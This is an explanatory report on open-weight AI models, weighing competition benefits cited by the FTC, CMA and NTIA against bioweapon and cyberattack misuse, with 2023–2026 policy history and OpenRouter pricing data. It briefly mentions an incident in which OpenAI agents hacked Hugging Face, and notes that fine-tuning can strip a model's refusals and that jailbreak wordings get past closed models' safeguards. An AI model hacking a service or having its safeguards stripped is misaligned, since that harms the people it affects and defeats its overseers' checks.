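# Open-weight AI models: the competition case for releasing them and the catastrophic-misuse case for restricting them

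## What open-weight models are and why two policy camps disagree about them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download. People can then run it on their own computers, study how it works, and modify it, according to Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is an Open-Weight Model?* Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it remotely. Some companies, including OpenAI, offer both kinds. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* presents its open models as a way for nonprofits, companies and governments to run and customise AI on their own infrastructure.

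Since 2023, officials, researchers and companies, mainly in the United States, have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. A developer who does so can no longer control who uses the model or for what. Competition officials like open weights because small companies can build on them without a large company's permission. People who worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks dislike them because terrorists and criminals can use them too.

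### What the weights are

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, the program converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations, and produces a fragment of the answer. It repeats this process until the answer is complete. Two models with the same program but different weights will behave differently, so the debate is nearly always about the weights.

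The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published the main US government study of open-weight models in 2024. According to the study's *Background* chapter, training sets a model's weights by exposing the model to a great many examples. For a language model, the examples are text, split into trillions of fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

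Someone who wants to use a model needs its weights and the code that runs them. Young (2026) reports in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that Meta released both for its first LLaMa model in February 2023. Retraining the same model from scratch would also require the training data, and many developers refuse to call a release "open source" without it.

### What a download allows

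Customers use a closed model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's machines. The developer never hands over the weights, and this gives it a good deal of power over customers. It can raise the price, retire the model or watch for abuse. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

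A person who holds the weights can run the model in private, on an office machine or on rented servers. This may be the only reason a hospital or a bank wants the weights, since patient files and account records never reach the developer. Some open models are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, quotes staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, on the gains in privacy and security. Running a model privately can also avoid security filters that block legitimate requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular site for publishing open models, had to investigate a hack by OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that act on their own. *Media Monitor* notes that Hugging Face's questions about the hack triggered the security filters of closed models, so it used an open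 one. But private use also prevents the developer from seeing criminals' requests.

Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a modest set of new examples, such as text in a language that the original data neglected. Other methods need no new data. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that the model takes up less memory, pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. NTIA found that such changes typically take much less money, computing power and expertise than training a new model, and expected the gap to widen. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can remove those refusals through fine-tuning and pass the altered model on.

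Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and customers can abuse the fine-tuning that some developers sell through their APIs. But the provider of a closed model can still check requests, inspect fine-tuning data and fix a weakness soon after finding it.

Finally, the holder can keep the model after the developer changes its mind. Hugging Face can take down a page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut off. NTIA did see one practical limit, which is that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order is easier to enforce than on a laptop.

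### The economics, in brief

An AI model has a high fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many copies it makes, and a low marginal cost, which it pays again for each extra copy. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around $100 million, while another copy of the file costs next to nothing. Running the copy does cost money, because every answer uses computing power. Markets with this cost structure tend to end up with few sellers, since the firm with the most customers can spread its fixed cost most widely and invest the most in the next version.

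A large fixed cost is also a barrier to newcomers, who must cover it before they can compete. NTIA noted that planners had requested $2.6 billion over six years for a shared computing resource for American researchers, while Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. According to one estimate NTIA cited, the cost of training leading models was doubling about every ten months.

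Switching cost is the money and trouble it takes a customer to change suppliers. A start-up that has built its product around one company's API may have to rewrite and retest much of that product to move to another, and the supplier knows this when it sets prices. Vertical integration means one firm owns several stages of the supply chain. Google, for instance, develops models and also sells the cloud computing that competing developers use to run theirs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that cloud market, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others pointed out to NTIA that no rule obliges the big cloud companies to host anyone else's models.

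### The two misuse worries

People can misuse open models in many ways, but the case for restricting them rests mainly on two, because these could cause harm on a very large scale. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter examines both.

The first concern is that a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. It could provide expertise that a would-be attacker lacks by finding and explaining the relevant science, then helping when the laboratory work goes wrong. NTIA separately identified biological design tools, software that works on DNA or proteins and might produce dangerous designs that aren't in any textbook. However, getting the information may not be the hardest part, because an attacker still needs equipment and laboratory skill to make the pathogen.

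A cyberattack involves far fewer steps between the model's output and the harm, because the output can be the weapon. A model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them could let a few people attack many targets at once. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first, so the net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster.

The relevant measure in either case is uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. In mid-2024 NTIA judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave uplift for weapons of mass destruction beyond what people could already find on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. Both judgements concern models that are now very old. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3,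 which the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

### Where each camp sees the danger

The competition camp sees danger in a handful of firms controlling something everyone else needs. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made this case to start-up founders in July 2024. Building a foundation model (a large general model on which others build many different products) takes engineers, computing power and data, which the largest technology companies already have. "If you control the raw materials, you can control the market," she said (Khan 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). A start-up with an open model can spend its money on a product instead of on training, and no supplier can ruin it by suddenly raising the price of API access. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, told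 MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. This camp also suspects the motives of some who warn of danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's complaint that companies which would rather not compete with open source are talking up the danger to get governments to require licences.

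The misuse camp worries about dangerous capabilities themselves, whoever ends up with them. It argues that models are acquiring skills that could help someone kill large numbers of people or disable important computer systems. A closed developer can catch some of the people who try, but publishing the weights permanently removes that check for everybody at once. Very few people want to commit such an act, but a single success could do more harm than a great many useful products do good. The claim is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in a statement that CSET reproduces, granted that open-sourcing had historically brought "substantial net benefits" for most software, and objected only to opening some highly capable models that it expected in the near future.

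Each camp's preferred policy worsens the problem that worries the other. Keeping the best models closed leaves more power with the few companies able to train them, and publishing them gives the same capability to people whom no company would accept as customers. The competition camp can also gather evidence more easily, because economists can observe prices and market shares as they change, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened leaves no data. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might emerge only after its release.

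Many people have both worries. In the same speech Khan called misuse by bad actors a serious risk, though her examples were voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images, which are ordinary crimes and far less severe than a pandemic. In CSET's collection, one statement against opening models begins by crediting the open-source movement with "an important role in AI". For people with both worries, the question is which models to publish and when, which a general view about openness doesn't answer.

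### From the 2023 order to the 2026 dispute

American policy supplies most of the landmarks:

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which commissioned the NTIA report.
- 25 July 2024: Khan spoke up for open weights on behalf of the FTC.
- 30 July 2024: NTIA published its report and advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them for the time being.
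- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order.
- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration backed open models in its AI Action Plan.
- July 2026: the Chinese model Kimi K3 set off a dispute over whether Washington should ban or limit such models.

President Biden's executive order on AI recognized both concerns. Section 4.6 acknowledges "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" when model weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments, and its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The report asked the government to monitor developments, including how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and to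 be ready to act.

Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records, but the plan that followed six months later, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more favourable to open models than anything in Biden's order. It gives the familiar reasons: start-ups can avoid depending on a closed supplier, businesses and governments can use AI on data too sensitive to send away, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also argues, as Khan had not, that America should have leading open models "founded on American values" because open models could become the worldwide standard in parts of business and research. The plan leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should create a supportive environment.

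The measures are modest, and none of them requires or pays anyone to release weights. The plan proposes a better financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics needn't sign long contracts with the giant cloud companies, and more computing resources for researchers. It also asks NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may bring new risks of cyberattack and of biological and other weapons, and it orders government testing of those systems. Its main safeguard in biology applies later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers.

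Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open-sourcing unexpected, since some in the administration thought China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped write one of the public comments on the plan, welcomed the support. He took the text to mean that a ban on Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely for now, as he wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*.

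That held for about a year. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which outranked most American models, and released its weights on 27 July. Amid talk of a ban, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, did not sign at first but did so within days. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, but repeated that open models are hard to fit with guardrails and hard to monitor. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every model, open or closed, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

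## How open weights are supposed to limit market power

The case that open weights restrain large technology companies comes mostly from competition officials, who made it in speeches and reports between 2023 and 2025. Companies have since taken it up. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from the July dispute, starts with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. The argument has four steps:

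1. Training a model costs a great deal and copying it costs very little, so a few large firms end up selling models to everyone else.
2. A developer that publishes weights gives other firms the result of the training without the bill, and they can spend their money on products instead.
3. Many companies can run the same published weights and sell access to them, so they have to compete on price and service.
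4. A customer can therefore leave a supplier that raises prices or cuts off access. The supplier knows this and has less reason to try.

### Expensive to train, cheap to adapt

OpenAI spent about $100 million training GPT-4. To recover that sum, a developer with ten million customers needs $10 from each, while one with a million customers needs $100 from each. The smaller firm has to charge more for the same quality or spend less on training and sell a worse model. NTIA compared AI models to books and television shows, which have the same cost structure, and contrasted them with cars and clothes, where much of the price covers the cost of making each item.

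Data can widen a large firm's lead. Jonathan Kanter was head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforces US competition law alongside the FTC, when he warned in May 2024 that AI needs so much data and computing power that dominant firms may start with a substantial advantage (*Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*). His successor, Slater, described in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition* how data had helped Google's search engine. More searches gave Google more data about what people wanted, the data improved the results, and better results brought in more searches.

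Published weights save a newcomer the cost of training a model from scratch. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave early figures in its first study of foundation models, in September 2023. Meta had trained its largest LLaMa model on 2,048 specialised chips for 21 days. Outside developers then fine-tuned LLaMa models into the chatbots Koala for about $100, Vicuna for about $300 and Alpaca for about $600. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though the CMA noted that developers tend to choose measures that favour their own models. Nobody had complained to the CMA about getting enough computing power for fine-tuning. But the CMA saw a weakness in this approach, because anyone who builds this way depends on somebody continuing to release good models for free.

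The newcomer must also run the model, and the computing bill grows with every customer. Few start-ups own enough chips to do this themselves, so most will rent them or pay a hosting company. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* shows that in April 2024 Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all offered Meta's models. Of the main cloud platforms, only Microsoft's Azure offered OpenAI's. A company that used Llama could therefore compare prices from four competing hosts, while a company that used GPT-4 could buy only from OpenAI or from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

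Closed developers sometimes use several hosts too. Anthropic's Claude 3 was on both Amazon's and Google's platforms at the time, but Anthropic, unlike an open-weight developer, could have withdrawn its model from either.

### A start-up faces a price rise

In this invented example, a start-up sells software that checks contracts for small law firms. Its monthly revenue is $100,000. It spends $20,000 on API access to a closed model and $60,000 on all other costs, including staff, which leaves a profit of $20,000. Then the model's supplier raises its price.

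If no other model is good enough, the start-up can pay up to $40,000 a month before it loses money, so the supplier could double the bill and take the entire profit.

Now suppose there is a downloadable model that does the job slightly less well. Hosting companies will run it for $18,000 a month. Rewriting and retesting the software costs $60,000 once, or $5,000 a month spread over a year. The weaker answers drive away customers worth $4,000 a month. Leaving the supplier would therefore cost the start-up $27,000 a month, and it should leave if the bill goes any higher. In general:

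highest bill = the smaller of (revenue − other costs) and (hosting + monthly share of switching cost + revenue lost to lower quality)

The downloadable model lowers the supplier's maximum price by $13,000 a month. The start-up gets this protection even if it never downloads the model, because the supplier knows that it could.

| Situation | Monthly cost of leaving | Highest bill the start-up would pay |
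|---|---|---|
| No usable substitute | No way to leave | $40,000 |
| Open model, several competing hosts | $18,000 + $5,000 + $4,000 = $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Much weaker open model, which loses $20,000 of revenue | $18,000 + $5,000 + $20,000 = $43,000 | $40,000 |
| Good open model, but a single host that charges $30,000 | $30,000 + $5,000 + $4,000 = $39,000 | $39,000 |

The last two rows show how the protection can disappear. If the open model is too far behind, switching costs the business too much, and the supplier can charge as much as before. If only one company will host the open model, it can take most of the money instead. RAND, a research organisation, similarly told NTIA that it expected the effect on competition to depend on how open models compare with closed ones in price and performance, and on what it costs to adapt and run them.

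A supplier might also cut the start-up off, perhaps because it plans to sell its own contract checker. If the start-up has a substitute, it pays $60,000 for the rewrite and then earns $18,000 a month instead of $20,000; otherwise, it closes. Khan had a precedent in one of the FTC's lawsuits against Meta, in which the agency alleged that Facebook had let outside developers connect their apps to its network and later restricted the ones that challenged it.

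A start-up that chooses an open model from the start is even better protected. It keeps the weights for good, as NTIA observed, and can move them from one cloud company to another without rebuilding its product. Businesses told the CMA that they might experiment with a closed model because it is ready to use, then put an open one into the finished product, partly because a closed developer might retire the model they relied on. Most of the businesses the CMA consulted had never switched suppliers, though, and the one that described the cost of switching compared it to that of changing other hardware or software.

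### What the officials endorsed

FTC staff published "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" on the agency's website on 10 July 2024. In a passage that NTIA quoted, they wrote that the history of open-source software "provides a vision of the value that could result" from open weights. They expected more innovation, competition and consumer choice, and lower costs, but warned that the lower costs would also help spammers and scammers. In *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, Jung (2024), a lawyer at a technology policy group, welcomed both the post's support for open weights and its warning. He thought the FTC could deal with the scams through its existing powers against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that a new licensing system for open models would discourage people from developing them.

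Khan's speech followed fifteen days later. Her main example was Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies have developed for more than thirty years. It now runs computers at the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. She told the founders in her audience that some of their most successful predecessors might never have started a company if they had needed to pay for proprietary software. She thought open weights could help people start AI companies in the same way.

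Khan said only that open weights had the "potential" to do this, and she named three problems. A company might publish its early models to attract developers and then close the later ones once those developers depend on it. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would gradually fall behind newer models. In the example above, the revenue lost to lower quality would rise from $4,000 a month towards $20,000, and the supplier would regain its power over the price.

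A developer can publish a model's weights and still use the licence, the legal terms that come with them, to forbid uses that would threaten its business. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described a mild case involving Stability AI, a British company known for its image generator. Stability AI offered a "Professional" membership only to customers with less than $1 million in annual revenue and fewer than one million monthly users. Larger customers needed an "Enterprise" membership. A start-up on such terms is independent of its supplier only until it outgrows the limits, when it has to pay the supplier's price or find another model.

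Khan's remaining concern was voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images, which she said were already happening. A consumer protection agency handles such harms every day. The CMA likewise noted that open models are hard to monitor for misuse and referred readers to its chapter on consumer protection. Neither agency weighed the benefits to start-ups against an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Their support for open weights is therefore evidence about markets and does not show that they judged the benefits to outweigh the risk of mass casualties. Of the public bodies discussed here, only NTIA set out to examine both the benefits and that risk.

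Khan also went further in her speech than in a statement she had signed two days earlier with the heads of the European Union's and Britain's competition authorities and of the Antitrust Division. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) warned that a few companies might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need. They were also concerned that the largest digital firms would extend their existing power into AI and use investments and partnerships to neutralise possible rivals. They wanted fair dealing, products that work together, and a real choice of suppliers. The statement does not mention open weights, and only some of the four authorities had proposed published models as part of the answer.

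The Justice Department was more reserved than the FTC in 2024. Its Antitrust Division held a workshop at Stanford that May, where Kanter didn't mention open models, though his guests did. According to the department's *Promoting Competition in AI*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called open source one of the best tools for preventing a new choke point. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, said the number of companies that matter in foundation models would depend heavily on whether open source could flourish. Both also wanted governments to regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves. Ng joked that someone could use an Excel spreadsheet to make a bioweapon, and compared a foundation model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or guide a bomb.

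The Division attached a notice that these views were not necessarily its own. George may be right, but a venture capital firm makes money when start-ups can get expensive inputs cheaply, so a transcript of his opinion is weaker evidence than a finding by the Division would have been. The Division's policy director, David Lawrence, was milder in an interview with Lawfare, saying only that open source has "some attractive characteristics" if the aim is a market that moves quickly and lets people in.

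The CMA was the first to endorse open models. In 2023 it proposed principles for the market, and under "diversity" it wrote that open-source models could help to "reduce barriers to entry and expansion" (Clifford Chance, 2024). It wanted open and closed models to coexist, and it expected developers to earn a return on their investment. By April 2024 it called the role open models can play in competition "crucial". By then it had also seen Mistral release its first models openly and then sell newer ones under paid commercial licences.

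The CMA was also concerned that many of the most capable open models came from very well-funded firms, since these could afford the chips and staff. One company told the CMA that open development depends on large technology companies continuing to allow it. If that is right, open weights can protect a start-up from one large company only while another finds it worthwhile to give its models away.

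### More apps, but the same few model makers

The most important limit on this argument comes from NTIA, which expected the effect of open weights to differ between two markets. It expected them to help competition a good deal among products that use AI, such as legal search tools and customer service bots, by lowering the cost of entry. But it thought they were "unlikely to substantially impact" competition in the market for advanced models, because a firm that wants to train one still needs enormous computing power.

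NTIA warned that open weights could create the appearance of competition without much of the substance. A thousand start-ups might build products on one company's published model while that company and a few others still owned most of the computing power and employed most of the experts. NTIA wanted other things alongside the weights, such as training data, research funding and access to computing power.

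Free software can be valuable without preventing market concentration. NTIA cited research that put its contribution to the world economy in the trillions of dollars, but also noted that today's dominant technology companies rose to prominence when open-source software was widespread. Linux, for example, helped the cloud industry grow, as Khan said, and three companies now dominate that industry. A free operating system made it cheaper to start a business that rents out servers, but the business still had to buy the servers.

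Hugging Face told NTIA that people had adapted open models to run on single graphics chips and even on ordinary processors. A customer who needs only a small model, for example to sort emails or summarise a document, can therefore do without a large cloud company. This doesn't help a firm that needs the best available model, because the largest models need far more memory and processing power than a laptop has.

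The cost of answering requests at scale may even favour the largest companies. The CMA thought that firms with their own data centres, or close partnerships with a cloud company, probably pay less to run models. Anyone can download the same weights, but a firm that owns the machines can sell the answers more cheaply. The CMA had heard no specific complaints about this in 2023, so it was only a possibility. By spring 2024 the CMA was also worried that cloud platforms, which offered customers a broad range of models, could become the established way to get one, and that their owners could then control what reached the customer.

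Open developers are also at a disadvantage in improving their models. A closed developer sees how millions of people use its model and can train the next version accordingly. The publisher of an open model usually doesn't see this, because people run their copies elsewhere. The academics whom NTIA quoted on this point also said that users customise open models in many different ways, which makes economies of scale harder to achieve. Slater's account of Google suggests how much this could matter. If each search improves a search engine and each conversation improves a chatbot, the firm that keeps its customers on its own machines has an advantage that publishing weights does not reduce.

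Critics' more basic objection is that free models could weaken the incentive to train new ones. If customers choose a free model over a paid one, the paid developer earns less and may invest less in expensive research. NTIA mentioned this possible risk but did not estimate its size. The objection is strongest against requiring developers to publish, which neither Khan nor the CMA proposed. A developer that publishes by choice has presumably decided that it can afford to, but its competitors also lose sales and had no say in the decision.

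Finally, NTIA considered what happens when many products depend on one model. A single flaw could affect all of them at once, and any group the model treats badly would get the same treatment from every product. More open models should reduce this danger by giving product makers more choice. But if one free model becomes popular enough, they may all adopt it, and its flaws would spread as widely as a closed model's.

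### After Khan

The post by Khan's staff disappeared from the FTC's website in September 2025, during Trump's second term. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, relying on a Wired report, added that the agency had removed two other posts about AI and consumer harm in August. It had deleted more than 300 posts in March, most of them from Khan's time as chair. When Gizmodo asked for an explanation, it received only an automatic reply because a government shutdown had closed the FTC's press office.

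The agency more likely removed the post while clearing out Khan's work in general than because the administration had turned against open weights. Trump's AI Action Plan had endorsed open weights in July. Slater endorsed them on behalf of the Antitrust Division in a speech on 18 September, the same month the post was removed. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reported the speech that day.

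Slater's reasoning was close to Khan's. She said that an open model makes "a key piece of input" available and removes a significant barrier for start-ups. She also argued, on political grounds that Khan hadn't used, that competition between models would protect the public from ideological bias. A foundation model can carry its maker's preferences into every product that uses it. In her view, a model isn't truly open if one vendor maintains it alone while exerting "unwarranted influence" and imposing restrictions.

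Read strictly, Slater's condition would exclude many models that people call open. Meta alone, for example, decides what goes into the next Llama and on what terms it is released. Slater may have meant only that the vendor must not abuse its position, and people who hold the weights can develop their own versions whatever Meta does. But her condition and Khan's first two caveats concern the same danger, which is that open weights protect a start-up less when one company controls the updates and the licence.

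The two officials differed more over what else the government should do. Khan called openness "just one way" to help start-ups and listed others, including a ban on contracts that stop engineers from joining a competitor and an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. FTC staff reported on that inquiry in January 2025, shortly before she left. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the staff studied deals linking Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft with Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that such deals could limit other firms' access to computing power and engineers and make it more expensive for a developer to change cloud companies.

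Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair under Trump, voted to publish the report but rejected those warnings as speculation from a quick and narrow study. He and his colleague Melissa Holyoak still wanted the FTC to make sure that the largest technology companies did not control AI innovators to blunt competition. The Action Plan then ordered a review of every investigation the FTC had opened under Biden, to find any that relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Slater pointed to the Justice Department's case against Google, in which a court had ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. That order addresses a shortage of data, which publishing weights does not relieve.

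Slater was also suspicious of rules that apply before anyone has done anything wrong. She compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel, and argued that established firms often lobby for regulation because only they can afford to comply. Holyoak and Ferguson had warned that early regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". These objections are relevant to proposals to test or license powerful models before release. An antitrust case can break up a company or force it to share data years after the offence, and the market may recover, but it cannot recall model weights once they have been released.

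## What the evidence shows about competition

Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed models of similar ability, and dozens of companies compete to run them. There is less evidence that they have lowered the prices of closed models, and very little on whether they have helped start-ups. The results differ across three markets: running models for customers, training the most advanced models, and selling applications built on them.

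Most of the figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of open and closed models through a single API. It publishes each model's price and the number of tokens the model handles.

### Cheap models with few paying customers

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Weighted by usage, the average price per million tokens was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed models. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Yet they accounted for only 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue.

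Many customers seemed to be overpaying. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67% and cost less than a tenth as much, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that spending would have fallen by about 71% if customers had left every closed model for which there was a cheaper open model with better scores. That reduction would save $24.8 billion across the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025.

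This is a very rough estimate. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market at most, and its users are probably more willing than most to try unfamiliar models. Test scores also leave out things customers care about, such as the cost of switching or distrust of foreign suppliers. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers may have had good reasons to pay more. Some could also have saved money with a different closed model.

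The benefit customers had already received was much smaller. Nagle and Yue estimate that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed substitutes if open models had disappeared. The estimate holds the prices of closed models fixed, so it leaves out savings like those of the contract-checking start-up in the earlier example, which could save up to $13,000 a month because of a model it never downloaded.

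### Hosting: many new sellers

Open weights have had their clearest effect on hosting. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 companies running models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers ran open models. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, an open model, but only two, OpenAI and Microsoft, for GPT-5, a closed one. Companies selling the same closed model seldom compete on price. For example, Anthropic, Amazon and Google all charged the same for Claude Sonnet 4.

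Fewer hosts compete to serve less popular open models. In December 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts, but 137 had only one. A start-up that depends on one of those 137 can still download the weights and run the model itself, but it can't use a rival host's offer to negotiate better terms.

Customers also have to check what they are buying. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Higher prices generally bought faster answers but not more accurate ones. On multi-step maths problems, the accuracy of a larger Llama model ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts, although all were supposed to be running the same weights. One possible reason is quantisation, which can make a model less accurate. A customer who tested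 the hosts and chose the cheapest good one would typically have paid half the top price.

Open weights have brought new entrants and lower prices to hosting, but not to the chips and data centres that hosting depends on. According to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026), Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion by August 2026, and the company had reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. If the purchase goes through, the leading supplier of AI chips will own the main site for publishing open models.

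Developers may also find ways to charge hosts. Moonshot was in early talks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that August about letting them host Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the resulting revenue. Customers would probably pay part of that.

### Who uses open models

Usage has grown quickly since Nagle and Yue's study, but how much depends on who is counted. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports a company survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Tunguz (2026), another investor, used OpenRouter's data. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payments by American businesses that use Ramp's spending software, and counts customers of platforms that serve many models, including open ones.

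| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | Open models had 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue |
| National Law Review | Menlo Ventures survey, mid-2025 | Open models ran 13% of company workloads |
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter, December 2025 | Open models had 25% of tokens |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 | Open models had 69% of the tokens that could be matched to a named model |
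| Ramp | US businesses that pay for AI, June 2026 | 5.8% used a model-serving platform |

Chinese developers account for much of the growth on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In the week ending 22 November 2026, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier the weekly total was 7 trillion, and Yicai's Chinese edition reports that eight of the top nine models then came from outside China. A Chinese model isn't necessarily open-weight, but the five that led in July 2026 all were, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

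Shares of spending are quite different from shares of token usage. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in August but roughly half of the spending (Fortune, 2026). In November, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on coding, the largest single use, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10%. A token from a cheap model counts as much in the usage figures as one from an expensive model, so those figures overstate how much business the cheap models have won.

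Ramp's data suggest that companies mostly use open models alongside closed ones. Of the businesses on model-serving platforms, 96% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that pays for AI. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the share of businesses on such platforms had risen only to 6.4% by the autumn. That share may include some businesses that use the platforms only for closed models, and it misses those that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

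### Have Chinese models forced American prices down?

In 2025 there was little sign that open models were pushing down the prices of closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet closed developers rarely changed their prices. Weighted by use, prices changed in about 10.5% of weekly observations for open models and 0.9% for closed ones. New closed models often launched at the same price as the ones they replaced, so customers got a better model for their money, but competition among closed developers could explain that as well as competition from open models could.

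Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported in mid-July 2026 that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut to counter both Claude and cheap Chinese models. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to a chart OpenAI published with the announcement, on which Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. Anthropic then dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes both companies' decisions to Chinese competition.

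The most expensive models were less affected. OpenAI's mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, became 20% cheaper, but its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, still cost $5 per million input tokens in late August, the same as at launch. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost twice that. An earlier study of AI pricing, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), also found that prices had generally fallen, but not for flagship models.

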